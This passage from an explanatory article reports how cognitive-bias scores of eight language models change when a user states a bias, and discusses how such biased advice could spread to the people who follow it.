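| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
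| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

A biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, but the increase came mostly from having any earlier message at all. In five of those six, the biased content itself lowered the score, though in Qwen2.5-72B the effect was too small to be significant. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models recognise an openly stated bias and counteract it, but did not test this.

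Models also did not adopt the user's particular bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was about the same when the user's bias matched the one in the test as when it didn't (−0.020 and −0.026), and the other models gave similar results. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, was the only bias that increased in all eight models, and it increased whichever bias the user had expressed.

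The scores ignore direction, which makes the increase hard to interpret. A model whose score rises from 0.35 to 0.44 could have become more biased, or less consistent because the conversation was longer. Signed scores would distinguish these two cases. All eight models are also much older than the best ones of late 2026.

### Whether users become more biased

The Waterloo team used pretend users, and Weerasekara and colleagues used messages written by a language model. Both studies therefore measured the advice, not its effect on the people who receive it.

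Advice can pass on a bias without changing how people think. Suppose officials support existing policies 60% of the time and otherwise identical new ones 50% of the time. If they follow a chatbot with the Waterloo averages in half their decisions, chosen at random, their support becomes 65% for existing policies and 42% for new ones, widening the gap from 10 points to 23.

How often people follow such advice therefore matters. The experts in Zheng's study were sometimes willing to adopt GPT-4's verdict, but they were comparing chatbot answers, not making their own decisions. Dolan quotes Maier's warning not to rely uncritically on language models, whose answers can be compelling on the surface.

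To find out whether advice makes people themselves more biased, researchers would need to randomly assign them to a biased adviser, a balanced one or none, and then test everyone on new decisions without an adviser. If the first group showed more status quo bias than the others on those decisions, its members would have learned the bias and not just followed the advice.
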